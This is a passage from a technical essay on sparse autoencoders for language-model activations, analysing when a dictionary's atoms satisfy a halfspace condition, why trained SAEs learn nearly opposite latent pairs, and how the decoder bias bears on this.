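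For example, suppose a third atom points along w₁ + w₂, which has length 0.14 when the cosine is −0.99. Activating both members of the pair strongly, at 1, gives the same reconstruction as activating only the third latent weakly, at 0.14.

### Many near pairs

A vector h has a positive inner product with both members of a pair exactly when

|h·(w₁ − w₂)| < h·(w₁ + w₂)

This follows from writing each atom as half the sum of the pair plus or minus half the difference. At a cosine of −0.99, the sum has length 0.14 and the difference has length 1.99. So h must have a positive dot product with the sum and be almost perpendicular to the difference.

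If a dictionary contains several nearly opposite pairs, a single h must have a positive inner product with both atoms of every pair. The sums of the pairs must therefore lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane, but this does not ensure that the atoms do. Take two pairs in the plane, one at 10 and 170 degrees and the other at −50 and 110 degrees. Each has a cosine of −0.94. Their sums point at 90 and 30 degrees, so they share a half-plane, but no half-plane contains all four atoms. A positive inner product with every sum is enough if h is also perpendicular to the difference of every pair.

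High-dimensional spaces have much more room for such an h. Choose a unit vector u and any number of unit vectors eₖ perpendicular to it, and give each eₖ a pair of atoms:

tu + √(1 − t²) eₖ and tu − √(1 − t²) eₖ

Each pair has cosine 2t² − 1, and every atom has inner product t with u, so the margin is at least t. The pair bound shows that it is at most t. The margin therefore equals t, and adding more of these pairs does not lower it. With t = 0.071, the cosine within each pair is −0.99. If the eₖ are mutually perpendicular, atoms from different pairs have a cosine of 0.005, and 2,304 dimensions allow 2,303 such pairs.

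Many codes over this last dictionary are unique, including, by the hyperplane test, every code that never has both members of a pair active. The normal to the required hyperplane is u minus t/√(1 − t²) times the sum of the active atoms' signed eₖ. Its inner product is 0 with the active atoms, 2t with their partners and t with all the others. A code with both members of a pair active is not unique, because every pair sums to 2tu, so equal amounts of both members can be replaced by the same amounts of another pair.

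### Balanced groups without opposite pairs

The corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin are d + 1 unit vectors in d dimensions with equal pairwise cosines of −1/d. In two dimensions they form an equilateral triangle, and in three dimensions a tetrahedron. The squared length of their sum is

(d + 1) + (d + 1)d × (−1/d) = 0

so all d + 1 latents can rise together without changing the reconstruction.

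In 2,304 dimensions, such a group has 2,305 atoms with pairwise cosines of about −0.0004. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, roughly 50 times as large. The condition fails completely for the simplex even though its atoms are closer to orthogonal than random atoms are, so a search for strongly negative cosines would not detect this failure.

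An antipodal pair is the smallest simplex of this kind, as *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (2017) points out in a discussion of optimal packings, which place a given number of unit vectors so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. *Low frame coherence via zero-mean tensor embeddings* (2017) quotes a theorem by Rankin that, among any n unit vectors, at least one pair has an inner product of −1/(n − 1) or more. This is because the squared length of the sum of all n vectors can't be negative. If every pair has exactly this inner product, the sum is zero.

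Spreading the atoms as far apart as possible makes the condition fail when there are at most d + 1 atoms, and also when there are 2d. *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope* proves that the most widely separated arrangement of 2d points has one point in each direction along d perpendicular axes, which gives d exact antipodal pairs. At these sizes, the atoms of a dictionary that meets the condition must be slightly less separated than the maximum possible.

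If the condition fails, the dictionary contains a balanced group of between 2 and d + 1 atoms. To find one, take a nonzero, nonnegative null vector v with as few nonzero entries as possible. Suppose a null vector u is nonzero only where v is, but is not a multiple of v. We can assume u has a positive entry, reversing its sign if necessary. Subtracting increasing multiples of u from v until an entry first reaches zero gives a nonnegative null vector with fewer nonzero entries, which contradicts the choice of v. The atoms at the nonzero entries of v therefore satisfy only one linear relation, up to scale, so there are at most d + 1 of them.

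The weights in a balanced group can differ. If no smaller subset of the group is balanced, removing any atom leaves linearly independent atoms, which meet the condition. Checking pairs, or even groups of a few hundred atoms, therefore can't establish that a dictionary in thousands of dimensions meets the condition.

### When every vector has an exact code

A dictionary in general position with more atoms than dimensions either meets the halfspace condition or gives every vector an exact nonnegative code, as the first section showed. Slawski and Hein conclude that in the second case, nonnegative least squares fits any observation perfectly, including pure noise.

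An exact code for a vector is then no evidence that the vector contains the features in the code. An exact code with at most d active latents always exists, but in 2,304 dimensions that could still mean 2,304 active latents. Any restriction on what the SAE can reconstruct must come from the encoder, which produces sparse codes.

This dichotomy does not cover dictionaries with an exact antipodal pair, because two opposite atoms are linearly dependent and the dictionary is therefore not in general position. An example in three dimensions is the dictionary with atoms e₁, −e₁, e₂ and e₃, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the coordinate directions. The condition fails, but the cone of these atoms contains only vectors whose second and third coordinates are nonnegative, so (0, −1, 0) has no nonnegative code.

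Moving one atom of this dictionary slightly can make the condition hold or make the cone the whole space. If (−1, 0.1, 0.1) replaces −e₁, the condition holds with h = (0.1, 1, 1). If (−1, −0.1, −0.1) replaces −e₁, adding the new atom to e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃ gives zero, and the cone becomes the whole space. The new atom has a cosine of −0.99 with e₁ in both cases, so the cosine of a near pair doesn't determine whether the condition holds. The outcome depends on where the sum of the pair points relative to the other atoms.

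### Why some atoms must align positively

The halfspace condition also requires some pairs of atoms to have positive cosines when there are more atoms than dimensions. This follows from a standard lemma in the theory of root systems: vectors that lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin are linearly independent if no two have a positive inner product.

To prove it, suppose a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ = 0. Move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side, and let s be the common value of the two sides:

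s = Σ aᵢwᵢ over positive aᵢ = Σ |aⱼ|wⱼ over negative aⱼ

The squared length of s is the inner product of the two sums. Each term aᵢ|aⱼ|(wᵢ·wⱼ) in this product is at most zero, so s = 0. But h has a positive inner product with every atom, so h·s would be positive if any coefficient were positive. Therefore no coefficient is positive, and the same argument applied to the other sum shows that none is negative.

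More than d atoms in d dimensions can't be linearly independent, so every overcomplete dictionary that meets the condition contains two atoms with a positive cosine. For instance, e₁, e₂, e₃ and (1, 1, −1)/√3 meet the condition with h = (2, 2, 1), and the fourth atom has a cosine of 0.58 with both e₁ and e₂. *Simplicial and Conical Decomposition of Positively Spanning Sets* (2020) calls sets that meet the condition negatively independent and gives an example of four vectors that meet it without being linearly independent.

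The lemma applies to every subset of atoms, so any d + 1 atoms must include a pair with a positive cosine. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, n atoms in d dimensions must then have at least n(n − d)/(2d) such pairs. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this is about 50,000 pairs out of 134 million, or 0.04%. In a random dictionary, about half of the pairs have positive cosines. This requirement is therefore weak at this scale, and meeting it is little evidence that the condition holds.

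### A recovery theorem that assumes the opposite

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE can recover the true features under assumptions that rule out the halfspace condition. They write each activation as Wₚx, where x has more features than the activation has dimensions. Each feature is zero with probability S and positive otherwise. The columns of Wₚ are the feature directions, and no two of them have a positive inner product. By the lemma, these directions can't all lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane.

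Cui and colleagues use an SAE with no bias whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder matrix. They show that, as S approaches 1, using the feature directions as atoms minimises the reconstruction error and the code recovers x. In this limit, almost every nonzero input has only one active feature. That feature's latent takes the correct value, and every other latent receives a zero or negative input, which the ReLU sets to zero.

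This is compatible with the failure of the halfspace condition because the theorem concerns only the code that a particular encoder returns, not the infinitely many other nonnegative codes that give the same reconstruction. A positive cosine would make a second latent respond to a single feature, so the theorem excludes it. Cui and colleagues remark that a TopK activation, which keeps only the k largest latents, could work with positive inner products. That is true when k = 1, since a unit atom has its largest inner product with itself, but for larger k the encoder would also keep positively aligned latents.

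Cui and colleagues also state that the optimal weights are unique, up to reordering, when the SAE has exactly as many latents as features. In their proof, they work through only the case of two orthogonal features in two dimensions and then assert the result for every Wₚ. Uniqueness is therefore less well supported than the optimality of the feature directions, which follows because these directions give zero reconstruction error on every input with one active feature.

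Cui and colleagues find that recovery fails when several features are active at once. Their first example has feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). They call this feature shrinking. No encoder could reliably avoid it, because the opposite directions (0, 1) and (0, −1) give the same activation for the values 1.0 and 0.8 as for 0.2 and 0.

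In the second example, three directions 120 degrees apart have feature values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Only part of this loss comes from the dictionary. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), a sparser code for the same activation. No encoder could therefore recover the original values from the activation alone. The SAE's code also doesn't reproduce the activation, and a better encoder could have reduced that error.

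The assumption of nonpositive inner products also allows at most 2d nonzero directions in d dimensions, a limit that Rankin's optimal arrangement of antipodal pairs reaches. A set that meets both this assumption and the halfspace condition can have at most d directions. Cui and colleagues test their theory on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 nonzero directions could satisfy the assumption. Some of the feature directions must therefore have positive inner products, unless the model that produced them gave at least 160 features no direction. Each SAE latent in the test still responds to fewer features as the features become sparser, which suggests that this trend does not depend on the theorem's exact geometry.

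Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, compares Cui and colleagues' result to older theorems that make specific assumptions about the data. Dorrell instead derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. Two independent sparse features satisfy the condition on pairs of features at every cosine, positive or negative, but two features that are never off at the same time violate it if their atoms align too closely. Optimality alone therefore doesn't prevent the positive alignment that the halfspace condition requires.

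### Random atoms almost never meet the condition

If the atoms are independent random directions, Wendel's formula gives the exact probability that all n of them lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin:

P = 2^(−(n−1)) × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Wang and colleagues quote the formula for matrices with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero. P is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes the formula easy to check in small cases:

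| Dimensions | Atoms | Probability that the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10 | 10/512, or about 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 12 | 67/2,048, or about 0.03 |

The probability that the condition holds is exactly one half when there are twice as many atoms as dimensions. In high dimensions, this probability changes quickly around that ratio. Wang and colleagues note that if the ratio of dimensions to atoms stays below one half as both grow, the probability that the condition fails approaches 1.

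For 16,384 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the probability that the condition holds equals the probability that 16,383 fair coin tosses give at most 2,303 heads. The expected number of heads is about 8,192 and the standard deviation is 64, so 2,303 heads is 92 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability is less than 10^(−2000). Random atoms are also in general position with probability 1, so when the condition fails, every vector in the space has an exact nonnegative code.

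### A small shared component can restore it

This tiny probability depends on the atoms having no preferred direction. Suppose each atom is instead a random unit vector gᵢ plus a small multiple of one fixed unit vector u, rescaled to unit length:

wᵢ ∝ gᵢ + cu

The inner product of gᵢ with u is approximately Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 1/48, or about 0.021, in 2,304 dimensions. With c = 0.1, an atom has a negative inner product with u only if the inner product of gᵢ with u is at least 4.8 standard deviations below zero. The probability of this is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ for one atom, and at most about 1.3% for at least one of 16,384 atoms. So u satisfies the halfspace condition with about 99% probability.

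The average cosine between two atoms is then c²/(1 + c²), or about 0.01, which is half the typical cosine between two random directions in this space. A change too small to notice in any one pair raises the probability from below 10^(−2000) to about 99%. The required c grows slowly with the number of atoms. With about a million atoms and the dimension unchanged, c = 0.12 still leaves less than a 1% chance that at least one atom has a negative inner product with u. A smaller c may also be enough, because some direction other than u could have a positive inner product with every atom.

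This calculation assumes that the atoms are random apart from the shared component. A trained dictionary could have the same average cosine and still contain an exactly opposite pair or another balanced group, so a slight common lean doesn't show that it meets the condition. Wendel's formula doesn't show that a trained dictionary fails the condition either, because the near-certain failure it gives is for random atoms.

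### The average-atom bound

Although a common lean doesn't guarantee the condition, its size limits the margin, which can't exceed the length of the average atom, w̄. If r is the average cosine over all pairs of different atoms, then

margin² ≤ ‖w̄‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)r

The average of 16,384 random atoms with no shared component has length about 1/128, or 0.008. Even if such a dictionary happened to meet the condition, its margin would be at most about 0.008. With the shared component of 0.1, the average has length about 0.1, so the margin could be as high as 0.1. However, the direction u guarantees a margin of only about 0.02, because the smallest inner product between an atom and u is typically about four standard deviations below the mean.

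If the average cosine between pairs of atoms is −1/(n − 1), the atoms average to zero and the condition fails. The condition can also fail when the average atom is long, because two opposite atoms break it even though they cancel in the average. For example, if 98 of 100 atoms in the plane point along (0, 1) and the other two are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average atom has length 0.98 but the margin is zero.

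## Why trained autoencoders learn opposite pairs

Trained SAEs contain pairs of atoms with cosines close to −1, which chance doesn't explain. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the most negative of the 134 million pairwise cosines is typically about −0.12. The three main explanations are that training fails to find a better dictionary, that the language model uses both signs of some directions, and that the training objective favours splitting an axis between two latents.

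### Quantities that vary both ways

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and one layer can add a multiple of some direction u while another subtracts it. The stream's component along u can therefore increase or decrease from any starting value. A model could track its progress through a sentence by adding u near the beginning and subtracting it near the end. It could use other axes in the same way to represent its uncertainty about the next token or which of two topics a passage is about.

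Take u to have unit length, and let s be the component of x − b along it. A latent with atom u can reproduce only positive values of s, because its activation can't be negative. Two latents with atoms u and −u can reproduce every value:

f₊ = max(s, 0) and f₋ = max(−s, 0), so that f₊u + f₋(−u) = su

At most one of the two is active on any token, and together they do the work of a single signed coefficient.

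However, an SAE can represent a variable that moves both ways without learning an opposite pair. Suppose position runs from 0 to 10 along u. If the decoder bias is at 0, every position equals the bias plus a nonnegative multiple of u, so one latent is enough. The SAE needs the opposite atom only if the bias is inside the range, so a full explanation must also include why training would put it there.

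### Opposing latents in GPT-2 small

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described opposing latents in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They inspected by hand the densest latents, meaning those active on the most tokens, in SAEs of different sizes and training set-ups for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among the ten densest, they often found two whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1.

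The two densest latents were the same in every SAE. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the context, and the other was active on about 35% and grew stronger earlier. The third densest, active on about 30% of tokens, had a large and nearly constant value on the first token and smaller, apparently meaningless values elsewhere. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, activated on repetitive text such as lists of dates. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable.

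Gao and colleagues conjectured that the pairs were symptoms of "optimization failure". On this view, the denser latent switches on for some tokens where it shouldn't, and the opposite latent cancels the error.

Under this conjecture, one latent cancels the other, so both must be active on the same token, whereas the two halves of a split variable are active on different tokens. Both accounts lead to opposite atoms, so the decoder cosines that Gao and colleagues report can't distinguish between them.

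Encoder weights are more informative. The encoder of Gao and colleagues computes W_enc(x − b), keeps the k largest entries and sets any negative ones to zero. If two latents have exactly opposite encoder weights, their inputs are negatives of each other, so they are never both active. To cancel errors in the denser latent, the second latent's encoder weights would have to point in some other direction.

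### Pairs with opposite encoders

Sun and colleagues measured both sets of weights. Their antipodality score for latent i is

scoreᵢ = the maximum over j ≠ i of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(atom i, atom j)

A score near 1 requires the pair's encoder and decoder cosines to be both near −1 or both near +1. Sun and colleagues found that the high scores came from opposite latents, not near-duplicates. Since no cosine exceeds 1 in magnitude, a score above 0.9 means that both cosines are below −0.9.

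Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and scores rose strongly with density. Sun and colleagues first saw this in Gemma Scope, an open suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found the same trend in three more SAEs, covering two language models (GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B), several layers and two activation functions (TopK and JumpReLU). JumpReLU zeroes every entry below a learned threshold.

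These scores are evidence against cancellation as the usual cause. Suppose one latent's encoder computes a·x + c₁ and its partner's computes −a·x + c₂. Both values can be positive only when a·x lies between −c₁ and c₂, which is impossible if c₁ + c₂ is negative. Real encoder cosines are not exactly −1, so some overlap is possible. Counting the tokens on which both latents are active would test this directly.

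### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

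With the dense subspace gone, the new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, at both 16,384 and 32,768 total latents. Longer training didn't remove the dense latents, whose number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps.

So dense latents depend on something in the activations. The experiment is weaker evidence about why they come in pairs, because removing an axis removes whatever the SAE would have learned there, whether that was a cleanly split variable or a poorly trained latent with a second one to correct it. The early plateau makes it unlikely that training was too short, but training can also settle early in a poor solution.

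### What the pairs encode

The role of the pairs' axes in the language model is better evidence that the pairs carry real signals. To find position signals, Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens onto each dense latent's atom, then correlated the projection with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the context. They used the projection instead of the latent's own activation because they suspected the direction encodes position even where the latent is off. Several dense latents stood out clearly on each measure. Those that track sentences and paragraphs were common before layer 10, and those that track the distance from the start appeared throughout the model.

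Another group of axes affects how confident the model is. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual vector into a score for each possible next token, and some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on those scores. But the model normalizes the vector's length before computing the scores, so a large component along such a direction shrinks all the scores and makes the prediction less certain. At layer 25, the combined activation of one opposite pair correlated strongly with the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed.

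The clearest case of variation in both directions is the first principal component, the axis along which activations vary most. Positions along this axis average zero when measured from the mean activation, so they must take both signs. Sun and colleagues found that one pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructed most of this component, with cosines above 0.75 to the axis. Changing the sparsity or dictionary size neither removed these latents nor added many more.

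This evidence covers only some of the pairs. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some are noisy sums of many sparse features. Such a sum could vary in both directions along an axis without being a quantity that the model represents.

### One latent or two

If nonnegativity causes the pairs, allowing negative activations should remove them. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues found this with AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. Dorrell gives no figures, so it is unclear how completely the pairs disappear.

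Dorrell also analyses when a nonnegative code should use a pair, in the simplest setting, where each data point is a single number x. The SAE minimises the mean squared error plus 2λ times the average sum of its activations. In one dimension, a unit atom can only be +1 or −1, so each latent points either up or down.

When λ is very small, the reconstruction is almost exact, and the penalty on each point is proportional to its distance from the bias. The best bias is then the median, which minimises the average distance. In the earlier example, a position variable is spread evenly from 0 to 10. With the bias at 0, the SAE needs one latent, whose activation averages 5. With the bias at 5, it needs two opposite latents, but their combined activation averages 2.5, which halves the penalty.

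An SAE needs only one latent for a variable that is 0 on 80% of tokens and 5 on the other 20%. The variable's median is 0, which is also its minimum, so no values lie below a bias set at the median. The average activation is then 1. Moving the bias to 5 would reverse the atom and raise the average to 4.

Dorrell finds that, in general, one latent is optimal if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the data points. Otherwise, two latents with opposite atoms are optimal.

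The threshold of one half follows from the reconstruction errors. Suppose the SAE has one latent, a share q of the points sit at the minimum, and λ is smaller than the gap to the next value. The penalty makes the latent fall short by λ on every point where it is active, a share 1 − q of the data. Since the bias can move freely, the errors must average zero at the optimum. The points at the minimum therefore lie λ(1 − q)/q below the bias. Adding a latent that points down reduces the loss only if this distance exceeds λ, which happens exactly when q is less than ½.

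Adding more latents doesn't lower the loss, even if some data points form a distant cluster. Moving activity between latents with the same atom doesn't change the loss, so giving the cluster its own latent has no benefit. When Dorrell trained ten latents on a scalar variable, only two became active, and their activations matched the predicted form.

The same error argument shows that each latent is active on at most half of the data. No error at the optimum is larger than λ in magnitude, and the error is exactly λ wherever the upward latent is active. If that latent were active on more than half of the points, the remaining errors could not bring the average back to zero. The two densest latents of Gao and colleagues, active 40% and 35% of the time, are within this limit.

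### How far the one-dimensional result extends

Dorrell studies an idealised SAE that can choose the best code for each data point, whereas a real encoder has to compute its code in one pass. In one dimension, this difference doesn't matter, because an ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the optimal activations, max(x − b − λ, 0) and max(b − x − λ, 0). In thousands of dimensions, with many overlapping atoms active at once, a ReLU encoder generally can't compute the best code.

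A more serious gap is that this explanation relies on a penalty on the size of activations, which the TopK SAEs trained by Gao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues don't have. They limit only the number of active latents. For the evenly spread position variable, one latent is active on almost every token whether the SAE uses one latent with the bias at 0 or two with the bias at 5. If the reconstruction had to be exact, limiting the number of active latents would give no reason to split the axis.

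The reason applies again if small errors are acceptable. Suppose the SAE can leave an axis uncoded on tokens within 1 unit of the bias and use the free slot for another latent. This frees a slot on 10% of tokens if the bias is at 0 and on 20% if it is at 5, because there are then tokens within 1 unit on both sides.

The gain is much larger for a bell-shaped variable. About 68% of its values lie within one standard deviation of the centre, but only about 2% lie within one standard deviation of a point three standard deviations below the centre. Putting the bias at the centre, with an opposite pair around it, would therefore save far more slots. Gao and colleagues noticed something like the resulting gap. Their two position latents seemed to switch off at low values, and they thought TopK was probably the cause.

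A variable can also be dense by the 10% definition and still need only one latent. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents that raise or lower the scores of tokens beginning with a particular letter. Of these, 21 were dense, about a fifth of all the dense latents in that SAE. Their antipodality scores varied widely, so many dense latents have no close opposite. The dense examples they list were active on 11% to 16% of tokens. If the underlying variable stays at its minimum on the other tokens, Dorrell's rule predicts a single latent. The rule also fits the finding that antipodality scores are highest among latents active on more than 30% of tokens.

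Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. Only four latents became active, one for each arm, and the bias settled where the arms meet, at the geometric median (a generalisation of the median to more dimensions). The four latents form two opposite pairs, so this small dictionary fails the halfspace condition.

### Why the pairs are not exactly opposite

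The two atoms in the one-dimensional optimum are exact opposites, but those in real SAEs are only nearly opposite. A likely reason is that the two latents in a pair are active on different tokens. With everything else fixed, the atom that minimises the squared error points along the activation-weighted average of what the other latents leave unexplained. Tokens late in a document may share properties that early tokens lack. If the other latents don't fully capture those properties, the atom for late positions tilts towards them, while the atom for early positions tilts towards whatever is left unexplained on early tokens.

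Suppose each atom is ±u plus a leftover of length e, rescaled to unit length, with the two leftovers perpendicular to u and to each other. The cosine between the atoms is then

−1/(1 + e²)

If each atom's leftover is one tenth as long as its main component, the cosine between the two atoms is −0.99. If it is one third as long, the cosine is −0.9. Adding the two atoms cancels their main components and leaves only the sum of the leftovers. The direction of that sum can determine whether the halfspace condition holds, so small and perhaps meaningless differences between early and late tokens could change the result.

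### Features that are themselves opposite

So far, each pair has represented one variable that can be positive or negative. A pair can also arise from two separate features that are never negative, if the language model itself represents them in opposite directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reports this arrangement in small networks that represent many sparse features in few dimensions. When two equally important features share one dimension, training assigns them opposite directions, u and −u. If their values are x₁ and x₂, the network stores (x₁ − x₂)u and reads the features back as max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and max(x₂ − x₁, 0). Both readings are correct if only one feature is present. If both are present, they partly cancel and the network makes an error. When each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, both are present in only 0.25%, so the error is rare.

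In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a network of this type and checked whether the atoms that match its features respond to them. The network had eight dimensions and 32 features, each absent 95% of the time. It represented 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents on the network's hidden activations. For each feature, Bal picked the atom with the largest absolute cosine to the feature's direction.

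All 22 features had a close match, but for two of them the matched latent never responded to the feature. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and the audit matched both to atom 78. That atom's latent was active on every test input with feature 1 alone and on none of the 500 with feature 8 alone. Features 0 and 5 shared another atom in the same way. When Bal moved the activations in the direction opposite to atom 78, the network's output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as its other outputs moved on average. Both features therefore lie along the same axis, but the latent responds to only one of them because it can't be negative.

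Bal concludes that the SAE learned a single atom for each shared axis. The matching rule can't establish this, because it ignores signs and picks only the best match. Even if a second atom had a cosine of +0.999 to feature 8, the rule would pick atom 78, whose cosine is −0.9997. Atom 78 points away from feature 8, so it can't reconstruct that feature with a nonnegative activation. The SAE must therefore have a second atom near −u, build that direction from several other atoms, or reconstruct feature 8 badly. If one or more other atoms gave the exact opposite of atom 78, the dictionary would break the halfspace condition.

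Dorrell's rule would favour a pair here too. The difference x₁ − x₂ is zero on about 90% of inputs, and feature 8 makes it negative on about 5%. The median is zero, with data on both sides, so the optimum has two latents. Each is active on only about 5% of inputs, which shows that opposite pairs don't have to be dense.

Pairs of this kind are probably less common in large language models. Sun and colleagues found that scores fall as latents become sparser, but if a dictionary had many opposite pairs of sparse features, its sparse latents would score high too. A stream with thousands of dimensions also has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, so two features are less likely to share an axis than in an eight-dimensional network. Bal's causal results come from synthetic data and a single random seed, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs.

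### Opposite directions and opposite meanings

The latents in an opposite pair can track different subjects within a document, rather than opposite concepts such as formal and informal writing. Sun and colleagues found such a pair in the Gemma Scope SAEs, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one text, one latent was active on facts about a casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another text, the two tracked healthcare and a press conference.

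Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering the model, changing its activations as it generated text. They removed the pair's subspace from the activations and then added a vector along one of the two atoms. A second language model judged whether the continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one latent or to those that had activated the other. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in this judgement went in the intended direction.

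The judge depended on examples from the same document. For the 11 best pairs, it rated at most about 5% of cases unclear when given such examples, but 53% to 80% when given examples from other documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that the sign of the axis marks which of two current subjects is active and has no fixed meaning across texts. They can't rule out that the axis has a general meaning that is hard to describe.

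Concepts that exclude each other don't need opposite atoms. Dorrell studies categories that never apply to the same input. If some inputs fit none of the categories, a dictionary with one latent per category and perpendicular atoms satisfies his necessary condition for an optimum. For two categories, the condition also allows opposite atoms if each category applies to at most half of the inputs. With a small penalty, the atoms follow the directions in the data. An SAE would therefore learn opposite atoms for formal and informal writing if the language model gave them opposite directions, and perpendicular atoms if it gave them perpendicular directions.

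Bal's audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 small also suggests that concepts on opposite sides of an atom need not be opposites in meaning. Eight of its 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, had the same atom as their closest match. Some had positive cosines with it and others negative ones, with absolute values from 0.30 to 0.70. These matches to estimated directions are loose, and Bal leaves open whether they reflect the SAE or the estimation method.

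### Which explanations are compatible

A signed variable in the language model varies on both sides of a central value, and the training objective puts the SAE's bias near that value. Since SAE activations can't be negative, the SAE then needs one atom for each side. One atom would be enough if the code could be negative, or if the variable stayed at its minimum most of the time. The same explanation fits opposite sparse features, because the language model's activations also vary on both sides of zero along their shared axis.

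An opposite pair can represent either one signed quantity or two nonnegative features that never occur together. Both can give the same distribution along an axis, so the activations alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Evidence about what the model computes is also needed, such as the results of the steering and entropy experiments.

Optimisation failure is a weaker general explanation. It doesn't predict the opposite encoders, and in Dorrell's one-dimensional problem the pair is the best possible solution, so a perfect optimiser would find it too. Optimisation failure could still explain particular pairs. Gao and colleagues saw no meaning in the less dense partners of the first-token and repetition latents, and later work doesn't show what those partners do. They may code leftover variation on the other side of the bias, which would make them meaningless to a reader but still useful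 for reconstruction.

If the opposite pairs came from failed optimisation, better training should remove them and might restore a comfortable margin for the halfspace condition. If they come from two-sided variation and a nonnegative code, they should remain even after better training, and removing them would require a different bias, code or set of activations.

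## How the decoder bias and centering bear on the condition

The decoder bias b has no effect on whether a finished dictionary meets the halfspace condition, but it matters during training. The atoms have to account for the differences between the activations and b, so the position of b determines which directions they must cover.

### The bias as a corner

Suppose the condition holds for some h. For any code f, the reconstruction b + Wf satisfies

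h·(b + Wf) − h·b = f₁(h·w₁) + … + fₙ(h·wₙ)

The right-hand side is zero when every latent is off and positive otherwise. Every reconstruction with any latent on therefore lies strictly on one side of the hyperplane through b perpendicular to h, which makes the bias b a corner of the set of possible reconstructions.

An average of points on one side of a hyperplane stays on that side. So if the condition holds, b can't be the average of the reconstructions unless the SAE leaves every latent off on every token. The condition also fails if b is a weighted average of the reconstructions of some tokens with nonzero codes.

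This argument constrains only the reconstructions. An activation can lie on the far side of the hyperplane if the SAE leaves the part that crosses it in the error. If the SAE reconstructed every activation exactly, b would have to lie outside the convex hull of the activations or at one of its corners. Sun and colleagues found opposite pairs in SAEs that have a decoder bias, so including a bias does not guarantee that training will put it at a corner.

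### The mean residual

Write r = x − b − Wf for the residual, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose training minimises the average squared length of r plus a sparsity penalty, and b appears only in the decoder. Moving b by a small vector then moves every residual by the opposite amount and leaves every code alone. At the optimum no such move can help, so the residuals average to zero. With m for the mean activation and f̄ for the mean code, this gives

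m − b = Wf̄

Dividing f̄ by the sum of its entries turns Wf̄ into a weighted average of atoms, and no weighted average of atoms is shorter than the margin. Therefore

margin ≤ ‖m − b‖ / (f̄₁ + … + f̄ₙ)

The numerator is the distance from the bias to the mean activation, and the denominator is the average total activation per token. If the bias equals the mean activation and any latent is ever active, the mean code is a nonnegative null vector and the condition fails.

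To see roughly how tight this limit can be, suppose each token activates k latents about equally, with nearly perpendicular atoms. The sum of the code is then about √k times the distance from b to the reconstruction. The distance from b to the mean reconstruction can't exceed the typical distance from b to a reconstruction, so the margin is at most about 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 active latents. If b is ten times closer to the mean reconstruction than to a typical one, the limit for 100 latents falls to 0.01.

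The bound can rule out a large margin but can't show that the condition holds. Suppose one latent is on for every token and accounts for most of the offset between b and the data. It adds about the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which pushes the bound towards 1 even if the other atoms form opposite pairs. Any nonnegative weights give a valid bound, so the fix is to leave that latent out and divide the length of the remaining sum Σf̄ᵢwᵢ by the remaining total activation.

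Real training may not get close enough to an optimum. Dorrell checked a related prediction on a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained with a penalty on the sum of the code. At an optimum, the residual's component along an active atom should equal the penalty strength λ. The median λ in training was 2.32 in his units, and the median component was 2.38. This is evidence that the codes had nearly converged, but it doesn't test the bias.

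### Biases shared with the encoder

Many SAEs also subtract b from the activation before encoding it:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

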